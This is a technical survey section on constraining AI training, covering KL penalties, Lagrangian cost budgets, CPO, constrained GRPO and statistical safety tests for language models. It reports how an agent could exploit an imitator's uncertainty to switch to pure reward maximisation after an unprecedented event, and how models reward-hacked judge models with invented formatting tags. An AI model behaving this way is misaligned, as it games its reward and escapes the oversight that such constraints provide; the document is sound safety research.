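### When the reference policy is an imitator

The reference policy is a language model trained to imitate human text, and its predictions of what a person would do are uncertain in unfamiliar situations. The discussion so far has ignored this uncertainty by treating the policy's probabilities as facts about acceptable behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent can exploit the uncertainty.

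Staying close to a model that imitates a trusted person doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. Suppose the person would never send a certain email, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance because it has seen few similar cases. Training the imitator makes the KL divergence from the person to the imitator small, in this case 0.01. But a policy that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the person.

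Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. One such explanation is that the person being imitated behaves normally until some unprecedented event, and from then on acts only to maximise the reward. No data from before the event can rule this out. If this explanation takes 20 more bits to write down than the ordinary one, it keeps about a millionth of the ordinary one's weight. Once such an event happens, an agent can switch to maximising reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it continues.

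More data about the person barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly over time than any computable function that increases without limit.

Their experiment tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 for each whole 256-token conversation.

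The agent learned to say nothing, which was a safe way to collect reward because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent used most of its divergence budget on the first few silent turns, after which Mixtral also predicted more silence. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, although they lowered the average divergence per token. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model above the agent with a budget of 20 in 89% of cases.

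The experiment shows that a model can diverge from the original once, to start a strange, simple habit, and then keep the habit with almost no further divergence. A limit per token would miss this, so Cohen and colleagues recommend looking at the total divergence. However, a silent teacher is harmless, and Mixtral is far from the idealised imitator in the theorem.

One proposal is to make the imitator pessimistic, using a method from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator will take it. If these minimum probabilities add up to less than one, the remainder is the probability that the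 agent asks a person for help.

If the set contains the true model, any policy within a given KL divergence of the pessimistic imitator is also within that divergence of the person. This approach combines three ideas from tabular theory: a confidence set, pessimism and a trusted baseline. It also has the usual difficulty that nobody knows how to compute such a set for a language model. Cohen and colleagues mention ensembles as a possible approximation, but are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

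### Does a cautious start make later training safer?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that caution in one stage of training can increase reward hacking in the next. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters by DPO at three levels of caution (β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38). They then trained each version further against three reward models and tested it on school mathematics problems. Their measure of damage, which adds up how far the reward models' scores exceeded true accuracy, rose with the level of caution, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

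The evidence is weak. If β had no effect, three results would still come out in this order one time in six, and Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs. The penalty in the second stage also increased with β, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. And the measure excludes periods when true accuracy exceeded the scores, although the gap reached −3 million in the least cautious run.

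The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the model's responses less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to improve honestly. But the entropy of the responses, a measure of their variety, was between about 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions, and the proof in their appendix shows entropy rising with β, the opposite of what they suggest. The experiment raises a reasonable question about whether caution in one stage carries over to the next, but answering it would take many more runs.

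### Training without the penalty

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers, including the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have generally dropped the KL penalty for problems with checkable answers. The Kimi team kept it for stability.

Whether this is wise depends on how reliable the reward is. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen models on the GSM8K maths problems, using either an exact rule or another language model to judge the answers. They also tested gradient regularisation, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward because the reward is more likely to be wrong there. The table gives true accuracy after training.

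| Source of the reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When an exact rule scored the answers, the KL penalty gave no benefit and limited the smaller model's improvement. When a language model scored them instead, training without the penalty reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Ackermann and colleagues saw models get undeserved high scores from the judge model by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

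Other results mostly fit this pattern. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty by subject and finds that a weak one, or none, can work better for mathematics. *Kevin* (2025), a model that writes code for graphics processors, stopped improving when trained with even a small penalty. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty made little difference to a small reasoning model.

The penalty was more useful for *GUI-Libra* (2026), an agent that operates software through its screen. Its training rewarded only some of the correct actions. Without the penalty, the agent's training reward kept rising while its test performance fell. *SAGE* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for GRPO without the penalty.

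Some of the penalty's apparent drawbacks may come from how developers compute it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that a common way of adding the KL term to the loss systematically pushes the model in the wrong direction. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, versions without this bias always did better.

Developers can also keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses these resets to stop the penalty from dominating long training runs. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation tests, resets raised the win rate of a billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%.

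For safety, however, a moving reference policy has the same weakness as the moving baseline in constrained policy optimisation. Ackermann and colleagues show that training to the optimum in each of i stages, and resetting the reference policy between stages, gives the same policy as dividing β by i. Suppose β = 0.05 and the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million harmful response by 0.07. Each stage multiplies the odds of that response by about four, so its probability is about four in a million after the first stage and 55% after the tenth.

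## Do deep networks trained under a cost budget stay within it?

A cost budget limits harm directly, unlike a KL penalty. Developers usually enforce the budget by penalizing cost during training and increasing the penalty while the network is over budget. Networks trained this way often finish close to their budget, but many exceed it repeatedly during training, and some still exceed it at the end.

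### A price per collision

Lagrangian training replaces the constrained problem with a single objective,

V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − τ),

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The policy takes a step that increases this objective, and then the multiplier changes by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α(V_c(π) − τ)),

where α is a step size. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, this takes only small changes to existing code. PPO learns from each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts λ times the same quantity for cost.

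The delivery robot's budget is 0.2 collisions per trip. If it takes the corridor with probability p, its objective is 6 + 4p − λ(0.4p − 0.2), so the corridor is worth taking while the penalty per collision, λ, is below 10 units of reward. Suppose the robot starts on the long route (p = 0) with λ = 0 and α = 10, and each policy step changes p by 0.02(10 − λ).

| Update | Chance of taking the corridor | Expected collisions | Multiplier |
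|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.40 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 100% | 0.40 | 11.4 |
| 14 | 55% | 0.22 | 17.1 |
| 20 | 0% | 0 | 8.7 |
| 26 | 58% | 0.23 | 3.3 |

The robot exceeds the cost budget at update 3, but the penalty weight does not pass 10 until update 9. The weight keeps rising until update 14, when the cost has almost returned to the budget. By then the weight is so high that the robot stops using the corridor. The cycle repeats about every 22 updates and never dies out.

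### What duality proves about the average

Finding the best policy in a CMDP is a linear program over visit probabilities, as in OptPess-LP, and linear programs have no duality gap. For each multiplier λ, there is a highest objective that any policy can reach, and the lowest of these maximums over all λ therefore equals the best reward within the budget. For the robot, this maximum is 10 − 0.2λ for λ up to 10 and 6 + 0.2λ above that. It is lowest at λ = 10, where it equals 8, the same reward that the coin-tossing robot earns.

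However, when the Lagrange multiplier is exactly 10, every policy has an objective of 8, including one that always takes the corridor, so finding the right multiplier is not enough to determine which policy the robot should use.

The update rule does limit how far the average cost of the policies can exceed the budget. Each update adds α times the excess cost to λ, and cutting λ off at zero can only raise it. If λ starts at zero, the total excess over K updates is therefore at most the final λ divided by α. In the example λ never goes much above 17, so after 1,000 updates the average cost is at most 0.0017 over the budget. The last policy may still take the corridor on every trip, because cautious policies offset dangerous ones in the sum, as they did for OptPess-PrimalDual.

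To use the average, the robot would have to store all 1,000 policies and pick one at random before each trip, and many of those policies would exceed the budget. With a table, designers can instead average the visit probabilities and get one policy that meets the constraint. Averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their behaviour, so developers usually keep a version from late in training.

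Neural training also weakens the theory behind the average. The proof that the reward is near-optimal needs a policy that nearly maximises the objective at each value of the Lagrange multiplier, but a network takes only a few noisy gradient steps before the multiplier changes again. Its costs are also estimated from a limited number of episodes. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent a mixture of two policies even if it can represent each one, which can create a duality gap.

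Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write that the convergence proofs for deep methods require the Lagrange multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Many policies are therefore likely to break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

### Damping the multiplier

Engineers call the plain update rule integral control because the multiplier is a running sum of past errors. Stooke and colleagues show that the policy's parameters then move like a driven oscillator, with damping that depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. The robot's reward and cost are both linear in p, so they have no curvature to damp its cycle.

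Their remedy is PID control, which adds a term proportional to the current excess and another for how fast the cost is rising:

λ = max(0, K_P · excess + K_I · sum of past excesses + K_D · rate of increase).

Adding 50 times the current excess to the robot's multiplier lowers the peak in expected collisions from 0.40 to 0.34, and they settle at the budget after about 20 updates. The robot still stays over budget for 16 updates in a row, longer than in the first cycle of the plain method, but it exceeds the budget by less. The controller reduces the overshoot but doesn't prevent it, because it responds to collisions that are already happening.

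PID control also needs careful tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tested it on a task with several constraints and found that only a narrow range of settings gave stable results. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study as evidence that PID control often fails to beat the plain update in practice.

Their own work concerns limits that apply in every state. Each state then needs its own Lagrange multiplier, the weight given to violating its limit, which a neural network has to supply. This makes the oscillations worse, because raising the multiplier near a hazard can also raise it in nearby safe states, and later training can erase the multiplier for a state that is still dangerous. Their method adds a penalty on the squared violation, which takes effect immediately. It also calculates a target multiplier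 for each state and trains the network to reproduce it, instead of following the gradient directly.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the fact that, for a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier λ. The exact best response therefore sets λ to zero when the policy is under budget and to its highest allowed value when the policy is over. The paper's method replaces this abrupt switch with a smoother response, and it kept average cost within budget in all six test settings.

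*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate controller, called active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It continually estimates how everything except the multiplier is changing the cost, and tries to cancel those disturbances. It also starts with a temporary budget equal to the current cost and lowers it smoothly to the real one, so it tolerates some early violations by design. The proofs show that ADRC tracks disturbances better than integral control does, but they apply to a simplified equation for the cost, not to the training of a network.

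### The guarantee behind CPO

At each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the budget. The search is limited to a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. CPO has no multiplier that builds up over time.

To predict the new policy's cost, CPO uses the states that the old policy visited and asks how much the new policy's actions would change the cost there. The prediction can be wrong because the new policy will visit different states. If the robot starts to use a side door, old data from the corridor say little about what is behind it. A small δ limits how different the visited states can be. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses this to bound the new policy's cost by

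τ + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from choosing one action by the new policy and then following the old one.

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Reducing the allowed excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, which would make learning extremely slow. The 2017 paper presents CPO as a practical approximation because the update with the full guarantee takes steps that are too small.

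CPO's guarantee covers an exact calculation of each update, but in practice CPO solves a simplified version. *TRC* (2023) describes how this version treats reward and cost as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that CPO's bound also leaves out the error from estimating costs with a limited number of episodes.

Experiments soon raised doubts about the guarantee's practical value. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. CPO met its budgets less reliably on these tasks than simple Lagrangian methods did. Stooke and colleagues summarise the comparison as showing that the Lagrangian methods performed as well as CPO or better. Joshua Achiam co-wrote all three papers, including the one that introduced CPO.

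### Costs late in training

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with more robots, tasks and visual inputs. Its accompanying study covered 16 algorithms in 54 environments. Ji and colleagues note that CPO's approximations occasionally lead to bad updates.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compares twelve methods on nine of these tasks, with a budget of 25 units of cost per episode. The paper's own method, also called CSPO, adds a correction to the Lagrangian objective whenever the policy is over budget. The correction is stronger where changing the network's weights has little effect on the cost, and weaker where a large step might overshoot. The table shows average costs over the last 100 rounds of training.

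| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24.3 | 25.3 | 19.6 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 25.5 | 26.4 | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| Hopper | 22.6 | 21.4 | 28.1 | 7.1 |
| CarButton | 25.8 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.8 | 24.6 | 27.4 | 24.0 |
| PointButton | 24.1 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 22.0 | 25.1 | 26.9 | 23.7 |

CPO exceeded the budget on four of these seven tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on three, although several of the differences are within the margin of error. PPO-Lagrangian never exceeded the budget by more than 1.8 on these tasks, but its average cost on another task, Swimmer, was 30.5. The 2019 ranking still holds on the navigation tasks, where CPO always had the higher cost. CPO was well within its budget on the Ant and Humanoid tasks. CSPO met the budget on all nine tasks, with one setting tuned separately for walking and navigation.

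These are averages over five runs and many versions of each policy, so they are weak evidence about the final network. They are also interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the values, so a method that was far over budget a fifth of the time could still look safe.

Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long CSPO took to return to the budget after exceeding it. On three walking and running tasks, the average was between about 2 and 7 rounds of training, and it was longer where the cost was more sensitive to the network's weights. Their count of how often each method was over budget excludes the first 30% of training, when the policy is least trained.

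### Costs during training

Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on CarButton, where a simulated car must press a series of buttons while avoiding hazards, with five random seeds for each controller. They measured violations as the share of all training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit.

| Controller | Episodes over the limit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplier | 89.8% | 84.1 |
| PID | 85.1% | 69.0 |
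| ADRC | 50.2% | 34.2 |

The reported figures imply a cost budget of 25. A policy with an expected cost of exactly 25 might exceed 25 in half of its episodes, so a violation rate of 50% could be consistent with a CMDP constraint. But all three average costs are above 25, which violates the constraint. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests on the same task, PPO-Lagrangian's cost late in training was 25.8. Different settings may explain part of the gap, but a policy's cost can stay well above the budget for much of training and still end close to it.

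ADRC's advantage depends on the learning algorithm and the task. With DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that reuse old experience, about 99% of CarButton episodes exceeded the limit under each of the three controllers. When PPO trained a four-legged robot to press buttons, fewer than 1% of episodes exceeded the limit under any controller. On RacecarPush, PID control had a higher violation rate than the plain multiplier, 71% compared with 58%.

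Some of the paper's other results need checking. The DDPG and TD3 figures for CarPush in one table appear in another as results for CarGoal, with the plain and PID methods swapped. The CarButton figures are the same in both places they appear.

Final policies can also meet the budget on average but exceed it in many episodes. On Swimmer, the final policies trained with PID control had average costs of 22.4 with PPO and 21.3 with TRPO, but exceeded the budget in 28% and 38% of episodes, respectively. ADRC reduced these rates to 14% and 12%.

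Methods that stay within budget from the start draw more on tabular theory. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) introduced CERL, which learns an ensemble of world models from camera images. CERL estimates a policy's cost under every model and uses the highest estimate, much as OptPess-LP uses pessimistic costs. Unlike SOOPER, it has no baseline policy that takes over during an episode.

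CERL uses a logarithmic barrier to keep the policy away from its budget limit. The barrier is a term in the objective that grows with the logarithm of the unused budget. The logarithm is 2.3 when 10 units are left and −2.3 when 0.1 is left, and it falls without limit as the unused budget approaches zero. The barrier therefore discourages violations before they occur, whereas a Lagrange multiplier starts to rise only after one.

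On three Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 25, CERL was the only method tested that stayed within the budget throughout training. CPO and LAMBDA each took about 1.5 million steps (1,500 episodes) to meet it. LAMBDA is an earlier method that also learns a model from images and estimates costs pessimistically, but it enforces the budget with a form of Lagrangian. As and colleagues believe the barrier was crucial to the difference. At the end of training, LAMBDA did slightly better than CERL on one task.

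The barrier's guarantee requires a safe initial policy, smooth dynamics and unbiased gradient estimates. CERL also assumes that its ensemble's set of plausible worlds includes the true one. According to As and colleagues, these assumptions are hard to meet, and a theoretical guarantee of safe exploration is practically impossible in general.

### When GRPO cancels the multiplier

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) brought the Lagrangian method to chat models. A cost model trained on human judgements scores responses for harm, and the budget limits the average score. Meeting the budget therefore means only that predicted harm is low on average, and a harmful response that the cost model scores as harmless doesn't count against it.

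Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found a further problem with using a multiplier with GRPO. The obvious way to add a constraint is to combine reward and cost into one score, λ_R · reward − λ_C · cost, which GRPO then normalises by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

Suppose all ten responses in a group solve the problem, but one of them is harmful and has a cost of 1. The rewards are equal, so all the variation in the combined score comes from the cost. The harmful response scores 0.9λ_C below the mean, and the standard deviation is 0.3λ_C. Normalisation divides one by the other, which cancels the multiplier λ_C and gives −3 whether λ_C is 0.01 or 0.99.

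Girgis and colleagues instead normalise the reward and the cost separately before applying the multipliers. The harmful response then gets −0.03 when λ_C is 0.01 and −2.97 when λ_C is 0.99, so changing λ_C has an effect again.

When both reward and cost vary within a group, combining them before normalising has a milder effect. It is equivalent to normalising them separately, then scaling each signal's multiplier by that signal's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the combined score. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the costs 0.3, equal multipliers give the normalised cost only 60% as much weight as the normalised reward.

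Separate normalisation is still not the exact Lagrangian method. Within a single group, it changes the ratio between raw reward and raw cost, while combining the scores first preserves it. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not preserve the original objective and justify it by how the multipliers behave in training, so the duality argument does not carry over directly.

The first comparison of the two versions used a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low, with a limit of 1% for each violation. When the scores were combined before normalisation, the agent drove both violation rates almost to zero even though the multipliers were small, as expected from the cancellation. With separate normalisation, violations rose towards the limit, so the agent used its budget, and results varied less between runs.

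In a mathematics test, the models had to write short solutions, with correctness as one of the constraints. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.7% of GSM8K problems when the scores were normalised separately, compared with 73.1% when they were combined before normalisation. PPO-Lagrangian, which has to train an extra network to predict future scores, reached 89.1%.

The third test used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan car journeys. Training aimed for 99% compliance with each of three rules. In real test scenes, the model with separate normalisation missed all three targets. It avoided causing collisions 95.7% of the time, stayed on the drivable area 92.8% and drove in the right direction 98.9%. This was still a substantial improvement, as it had stayed on the drivable area only 78.9% of the time before this training. In synthetic scenes that tested recovery from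 mistakes, the rates were between 83% and 90%.

### Limiting how often a model gets worse

Training a language model for a new task can weaken its earlier safety training. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) measures this on prompts with known safe replies. For each prompt, the degradation is the drop in the safe reply's log-probability relative to a reference policy.

A limit on the average degradation allows good results to offset bad ones. If the log-probability falls by 1 on half the prompts and rises by 1 on the other half, the average degradation is zero. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that even if degradation can never be negative, a limit on the average still allows large degradation on some prompts. If the average may be at most 0.01, nearly 10% of prompts can have a degradation above 0.1.

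They therefore use a chance constraint, which limits the share of prompts whose degradation exceeds a threshold. In their main experiments, at most 5% of prompts may have a degradation above 0.1, or a fall of about 10% in the safe reply's probability. This differs from a limit on the probability of harm, since a model can give a harmful reply to a prompt on which it has not become worse.

Counting prompts above a threshold gives no useful gradient, so training uses a smoother condition that implies the chance constraint. In the experiments, each prompt contributes ten times its degradation, or zero if it improves, and the average contribution must be at most 0.05. This still limits average degradation, to 0.005, but improvements on some prompts can't offset degradation on others. In that respect it resembles the stricter measure of constraint violation from tabular theory.

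The method enforces this condition by checking at each step whether the ordinary update would bring the model too close to the limit and, if so, making the smallest correction that prevents this. It doesn't use a multiplier that builds up over time. With exact gradients and sufficiently small steps, a model that starts within the limit stays there. In practice, the gradients come from small batches, so the model can still exceed the limit.

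To test the method, Entesari and Fazlyab gave three models extra safety training and then fine-tuned them on data in which half the examples were harmful. They used a classifier to judge the models' responses to 700 new harmful prompts. The table shows the share of harmful responses when the new task was GSM8K.

| Model | After safety training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
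| Qwen, 4 billion | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% |

The constraint preserved almost all of the models' existing safety, but they improved less on the new task than with ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17% to 27%, compared with 63% after ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint limits only how much less safe a model becomes than its reference policy, so the result depends on how safe that policy is. Llama gave harmful responses to 55% of the prompts before the extra safety training and to more of them afterward, and the constraint then held it near the higher rate.

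## Can a finished network be tested to a stated confidence?

Even if nobody can prove that training keeps a network's average harm within a set limit, developers can test the finished network. If the test cases are new and come from the same source as the cases the network will face in use, they can calculate an upper bound on its average harm, with a stated chance of error. The bound holds whatever the network's size or design. It is most useful for common harms, because showing with 95% confidence that a harm occurs less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

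### Why the network's design does not matter

Suppose developers freeze the delivery robot's network and record 4,000 trips, each with a cost of 1 if the robot hit anything and 0 if it did not. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average cost is at most

observed average + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of trips. This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave OptPess-LP its margins. With δ = 10% the margin is 0.017, so a robot that had collisions on 18% of the trips passes a limit of 20%. Neither the number of states nor the number of weights appears in the formula.

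The test needs far less data than a confidence set over models because it estimates one number for one policy, but developers must choose that policy without using the test data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) illustrates the risk with two unsafe policies. If each has a chance δ of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 2δ. A training run compares far more than two policies, so passing a test on the run's own training data is very weak evidence that the final policy is safe.

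### Testing a policy that has never run

Their method starts from records of an old policy, a minimum acceptable performance and a value of δ. It uses a fifth of the records to choose one candidate, favoring policies predicted to pass the test. It then tests that candidate once on the rest. If a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance reaches the minimum, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

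The candidate has never run, so the method reweights the old records. If the old policy took the corridor on 10% of trips and the candidate would take it on 50%, each recorded corridor trip counts five times, the ratio of the two probabilities. When a task has many steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance, but a few records with large weights can dominate it.

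Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh compared three ways of turning the estimate into a bound. A concentration inequality, like Hoeffding's but better suited to large weights, makes no false assumptions but needs the most data. Student's t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed. The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average by resampling the records, and needs the least data. On mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must get up a hill, they found a safe improvement after 900 recorded attempts with the inequality and after as few as 50 with the bootstrap. The methods wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time on mountain car, and never on a small grid or on real marketing data, although δ was 5%.

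Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended this design to any harm that a user can measure. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy or model the algorithm returns, and g is positive when that result is unacceptable. The probability is over random draws of the data, so the guarantee concerns how often the algorithm returns something unacceptable.

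In one of their tests, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a treatment that made low blood sugar more common, and it could improve on the initial treatment with one to five months of data. An ordinary algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised it. An algorithm of the same Seldonian design also predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students, and kept its average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other with a confidence of about 95%.

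The framework does not cover harms the user never thought to measure. An earlier version, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), also concedes that no method can guarantee that undesirable behaviour never occurs.

### A safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian design to Safe RLHF in a four-step method called HC-RLHF.

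1. **Split the prompts.** Developers set some aside for the test, 4,000 in the main experiments.
2. **Train a candidate.** A Lagrange multiplier enforces a stricter limit than the real one. The average cost plus K standard deviations must be within the budget.
3. **Bound its harm.** The candidate answers the reserved prompts, and a cost model scores the answers. A t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost.
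4. **Decide.** If the bound is within the budget, HC-RLHF returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

With 128 responses per training batch, K is about 0.5. The final test adds only about 0.02 standard deviations, because it averages over 4,000 responses. The large margin in training makes the candidate likely to pass.

No reweighting is needed, because the candidate generates new responses that go only to the cost model. If the candidate fails the test, developers may go back to the original model. In the proof, "No Solution Found" is safe by definition, but going back to the original model is safe only if that model is safe.

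Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on two Qwen models and a Llama model with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest model, using δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the budget. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% that δ allows. But the trials drew their training sets by resampling, so they were not fully independent. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

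In another experiment, they trained the Llama model with five increasingly strict budgets. HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF met only the three loosest, with one run per budget. A GPT model compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties.

The budget of zero in these experiments has no fixed meaning. The cost model learns only from comparisons, so adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well and could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF includes training terms that push the cost model's scores up for harmful responses and down for harmless ones, which helps anchor the scale, but HC-RLHF omits them. Even on the chosen scale, 1% to 3% of the accepted models' responses counted as harmful, because the constraint limits only the average cost.

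The t-test can also fail when a harm is rare but very severe. Suppose ordinary responses cost −0.5 and one in 10,000 costs 10,000. The true average is 0.5, so the model is over a budget of zero. But a sample of 4,000 responses has a 67% chance of containing no harmful one, in which case the model passes. Chittepu and colleagues offer an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a known limit on the cost. If that limit is 10,000, the margin is about 170, so even a model that gave only ordinary responses would fail.

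### Conformal risk control

A Seldonian test can only accept or reject a finished model. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts an untested policy until its estimated risk is acceptable. The method builds on conformal risk control, which uses past cases to choose a setting, such as how confident a system must be before it makes a claim.

Suppose there are 99 past cases with losses between 0 and 1, and the user will accept an average loss of up to 0.1. The method assigns the next case the worst possible loss, 1, and picks the least cautious setting at which the past losses add up to at most 9, so that the total over all 100 cases is at most 10. If the next case is equally likely to be any of the 100, its expected loss is at most 0.1.

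The original proof requires that more caution never increases the loss. This requirement can fail if the loss is the share of false claims in an answer. An answer with three true claims and one false one is 25% false, but a stricter confidence threshold might remove two of the true claims and leave it 50% false. Prinster and colleagues' version starts from the safest setting and relaxes it gradually, stopping before the first setting that fails. Its guarantee has an extra term, which is small if replacing one past case barely changes the chosen setting.

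They tested this version on GPT-3.5's answers to about 4,850 medical questions, which another model had divided into separate claims. The method removed claims below a confidence threshold. For 20 targets from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the target, and the answers kept at least as many true claims as with two existing methods. GPT-3.5 also decided which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, so the result depends on how accurately it judged them.

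### Capping the likelihood ratio

Conformal policy control applies the same idea to a policy:

1. **Collect data.** The agent runs a safe policy π₀ and records its actions and any violations. Developers reserve some of the records for calibration.
2. **Optimise.** Developers train a new policy π_new by any method.
3. **Cap the ratio.** They limit the new policy's probability for each action a to min(π_new(a), cap × π₀(a)), then rescale the probabilities to add up to one.
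4. **Calibrate the cap.** They raise the cap from a very low value. At each value they reweight the records to estimate the capped policy's risk, counting the next case as a violation. They keep the last cap before the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance.
5. **Sample.** The agent draws an action from π_new and accepts it with probability min(1, cap × π₀(a)/π_new(a)). If it rejects the action, it draws again.

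Suppose the robot's safe policy takes the corridor on 10% of trips and the new policy takes it on 90%. A corridor trip has a 40% chance of one collision, and the long route has none.

| Cap | Share of trips through the corridor | Collisions per trip | Draws accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10% | 0.04 | 11% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 20% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.30 | 40% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.36 | 100% |

If the tolerance is 0.2 and the risks are known exactly, the best cap is 1, which gives the coin-tossing robot from the start of the report. With 1,000 calibration trips whose results match these averages, the robot may use the corridor 49% of the time. With 100 trips, the limit falls to 42% because the assumed violation on the next trip has more weight.

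A confidence set would model what might happen in the corridor. Conformal policy control needs no such model, because the agent can compute the probabilities of its actions under both policies and has recorded their outcomes. It also lets the user state a tolerable risk directly, whereas the weight of a KL penalty does not directly correspond to a level of risk.

The theorem bounds the expected loss by

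α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where α is the tolerance, B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in the cap when one calibration record is replaced. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.24. This is an average over possible calibration sets. A procedure that chose a policy with a 10% collision rate nine times in ten, and one that always crashed the rest of the time, would average 19% and meet a tolerance of 20%. A Seldonian guarantee with δ = 5% would rule that out.

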